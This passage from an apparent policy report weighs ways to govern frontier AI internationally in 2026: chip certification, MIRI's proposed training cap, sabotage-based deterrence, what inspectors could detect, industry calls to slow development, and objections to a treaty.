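
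This approach addresses inconsistent national rules directly, because it penalizes countries for loose ones. It would do less about a race between the two leaders. Certification would be weak without the United States, which designs many of the best chips and has a huge market. But the United States has no federal law that requires frontier developers to test their models. The scheme would therefore exclude the country best placed to enforce it, unless the standard required only what the United States already does, which would change little. Military projects would fall outside the scheme, and customs officers would find it hard to stop an open-weight model or to tell whether an imported machine part had been designed with a banned model.

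### Capping training

MIRI's proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), begins with a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would forbid training runs above a set number of arithmetic operations, track AI chips, and verify how their owners use them. They would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes compliance harder to verify. People could keep using existing AI systems.

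The cap is enforced through chips because large training runs need so many of them. A chip like Nvidia's H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and might achieve 40 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, 10,000 chips would reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, in 29 days. With 1,000 chips it would take more than nine months, giving inspectors far more time to notice the training run.

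A country could also comply for years and then expel the inspectors. If it had a million such chips in declared data centres, it could complete a run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations in 29 days. Other countries would have that long to respond, and some would spend that time debating whether the withdrawal was a bluff. Reducing the number of chips in each country would give more warning, but would also take away computing power that hospitals, companies and scientists use for harmless purposes.

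MIRI's team believes the agreement would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it when the team proposed it, but acknowledges that the political will did not exist and that advances in AI could make it less effective. The prohibition on research is the hardest part to accept because it would cover ideas as well as machines, and enforcing it would require governments to monitor scientists.

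### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare their approach, "mutual assured AI malfunction", to nuclear deterrence. In their theory, no government tries to dominate others through AI because each expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The rivals might begin with covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run and, if these failed, bomb the data centre. The three argue that the leading AI powers are already in this position.

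The threat of sabotage has to be believable. Suppose B thinks A's project might give A lasting control over B, which B would count as a loss of 100. Sabotage would bring a 10 per cent risk of a war in which B would lose 300, so the expected loss is 30. If sabotage is certain to work, B gains by attacking if it thinks A's chance of gaining control is above 30 per cent. If sabotage works only half the time, that threshold rises to 60 per cent. A can therefore weaken the threat by keeping copies of its model in several places, but this gives B a reason to attack before A has made them.

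Nuclear deterrence depends on an event that everyone can recognise, but progress in AI is gradual. B might attack a project that only aims to design medicines, or fail to notice a dangerous one. If A's officials believe they are a few weeks from success, they may hurry to finish before anyone can stop them. Deterrence also does nothing to stop a careless project that no rival finds threatening. Its great advantage is that it requires neither trust nor a signed agreement, so a treaty's members might also fall back on it if a country left. But because a mistake could start a war, deterrence is a poor substitute for a treaty while a treaty is still possible.

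### What inspectors could see

Neither the September nor the November agreement between the United States and China provides for inspections. If the two countries agreed to inspections, they could combine several methods.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and ownership records | How many chips each buyer received | Smuggled or secretly made chips, and who rents computing time on the declared ones |
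| Visits to data centres | Whether the declared chips are there, and how their owner has connected them | Undeclared sites |
| Electricity use and satellite images | Large undeclared data centres | Small sites, and what any site is computing |
| Logs kept by the chips | Whether a training run matches what the owner declared | Chips without the feature, and logs that the owner has falsified |
| Spies and whistleblowers | Secret plans and better algorithms | Anything that no informant knows about |

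Records work well for tracking registered chips. If 1 per cent of them are missing and inspectors look for 300 chosen at random, the inspectors have a 95 per cent chance of discovering that at least one is missing. This would not prove cheating, since companies also lose and discard equipment, but the inspectors would know where to ask more questions.

Inspectors who lost track of even a small share of a country's chips could miss a large training run. Suppose China received all of the nearly 880,000 chips that American officials had approved by May 2026. If inspectors lost track of 1 per cent of them, and the chips performed like H100s, the missing 8,800 could complete a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about 33 days. They and their cooling would use roughly 12 megawatts, about as much as 10,000 American homes. A site that small could pass for an ordinary factory in satellite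 images, though a data centre a hundred times the size would be easy to spot.

Records kept by American chip companies would also contain little information about chips made in China. Bessent attributed China's small orders for Nvidia's H200 to its effort to build its own chips. He thinks Chinese manufacturers are many years behind, but an agreement meant to last would have to include their factories. The new American limits on remote access point to another gap in the records. A Chinese company can rent chips in a third country's data centre, so a record of who owns a chip does not show who is using it.

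Splitting a training run over many sites makes it harder to find. Ten sites with 1,000 chips each would finish a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 36 days, even if slow connections between them wasted a fifth of their capacity. A rule that covered only sites with more than 5,000 chips would miss all ten. Inspectors could lower the limit, but they would then have to visit many more innocent sites. They could instead add up all the chips that one company controls, but the company could evade this by holding its chips through several other companies.

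Better algorithms are a more serious problem because they don't show up in a chip register. Suppose they halve the computing needed for a given level of capability every year. After three years, a model that once took 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train would take an eighth as many, and 1,000 chips could train it in 36 days instead of more than nine months. A fixed cap would then permit more capable models each year. To hold capability steady, governments would have to keep lowering the cap and inspect ever smaller sites.

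Inspectors must also tell training apart from ordinary use. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing answers to be scored, which from outside the building looks much like answering customers. Chips that stored occasional snapshots of the model could help, because a change in its parameters between snapshots would show that somebody was training it. This would work only if the owner trusted that the snapshots would not leak a valuable model and the inspectors trusted that the owner had not tampered with the chip. Even in their friendly review of OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research had not verified the company's repairs when they reported.

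Verification could therefore probably expose a secret data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips, but it offers much less assurance against a small, efficient project in a country that resists inspections. Inspections might also reveal who is ahead, which could speed up a close race, so negotiators may prefer checks that show only whether a company has kept to the limit.

### The 2026 calls to slow down

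In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps: companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, the industry would coordinate the pace of progress, and governments would then cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match that commitment, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

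This support is strongest for the easiest step, admitting evaluators, which a company can do while still working at full speed. To coordinate their pace, companies would each have to give up revenue on the understanding that the others would too, and competition law often forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Governments might have to grant an exemption or set the pace themselves. The evaluators could still help with the later steps, because a company is more likely to wait if somebody it trusts can confirm that its rivals are waiting.

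On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer and a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, warned against a "handover" of society to AI and wrote that researchers must leave their default path, VOA reports. In response, Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat in the US House of Representatives, called for Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence.

Mark Zuckerberg, Wang's chief executive, had been less enthusiastic about a general slowdown. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he implied the industry did not need one, and cited Meta's decision to delay a model as an example of a company acting responsibly by itself. Trump rejected the idea more firmly, saying in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* that other people want to stop American progress because the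 country leads China "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half".

If Trump is right about the lead, America can slow down with less risk than he suggests. If American companies worked at half their present speed while Chinese companies continued at full speed, a 12-month lead would last two years, long enough to test some safeguards and negotiate. A three-month lead would last only six months. If Chinese developers depend partly on copying American models, they would slow down too, and the lead would last longer. The case against slowing is therefore stronger for people who think the lead is small, such as McGuire, who says China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

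### Objections to an agreement

Many critics expect governments to cheat on such agreements. The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention on a huge scale, and a government that secretly built a far more capable AI than anyone else's might gain much more than it could from anthrax. Supporters can answer that large training runs need so many chips and so much electricity that they are easier to detect than a few fermenters. This is true for now, but will become less so as algorithms improve. For example, if inspectors have a 30 per cent chance each year of finding a secret project, they have a 66 per cent chance of finding one that takes three years, but only a 30 per cent chance if better algorithms let it finish in one.

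Another objection is that an agreement could concentrate too much power. Kratsios rejects what he calls "a globalist scheme of control". People who don't share his politics may still worry about an authority that can decide who may train an AI model, search data centres and restrict research. A permanent cap might also protect the companies and countries that already have the best models. But a race that ends with one company or government far ahead would concentrate power too, with fewer rules about how to use it. The danger depends on the agreement's design. An agency that only counts chips has much less power than one that runs the most capable systems itself, and certification leaves enforcement to many separate governments.

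Some people would rather strengthen national rules and keep international cooperation loose. Sam Bresnick, of Georgetown University, told VOA that the most realistic goal for the two countries was to begin talking about how each sees the risks and what it can do within its own system to reduce them. A government can pass a reporting law without waiting for its rival, and every stronger international agreement depends on such laws, since a country cannot declare training runs that its own companies have not reported to it. Loose cooperation also avoids deadlock because it does not require everyone's consent.

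National rules do not cover a dangerous system built abroad. If one country's mistake could kill people everywhere, governments would eventually need to limit one another's work. A system of inspections could take years to build, so those who favour waiting for clearer evidence of danger could start testing chip registers and inspections now, before anyone agrees to a cap.
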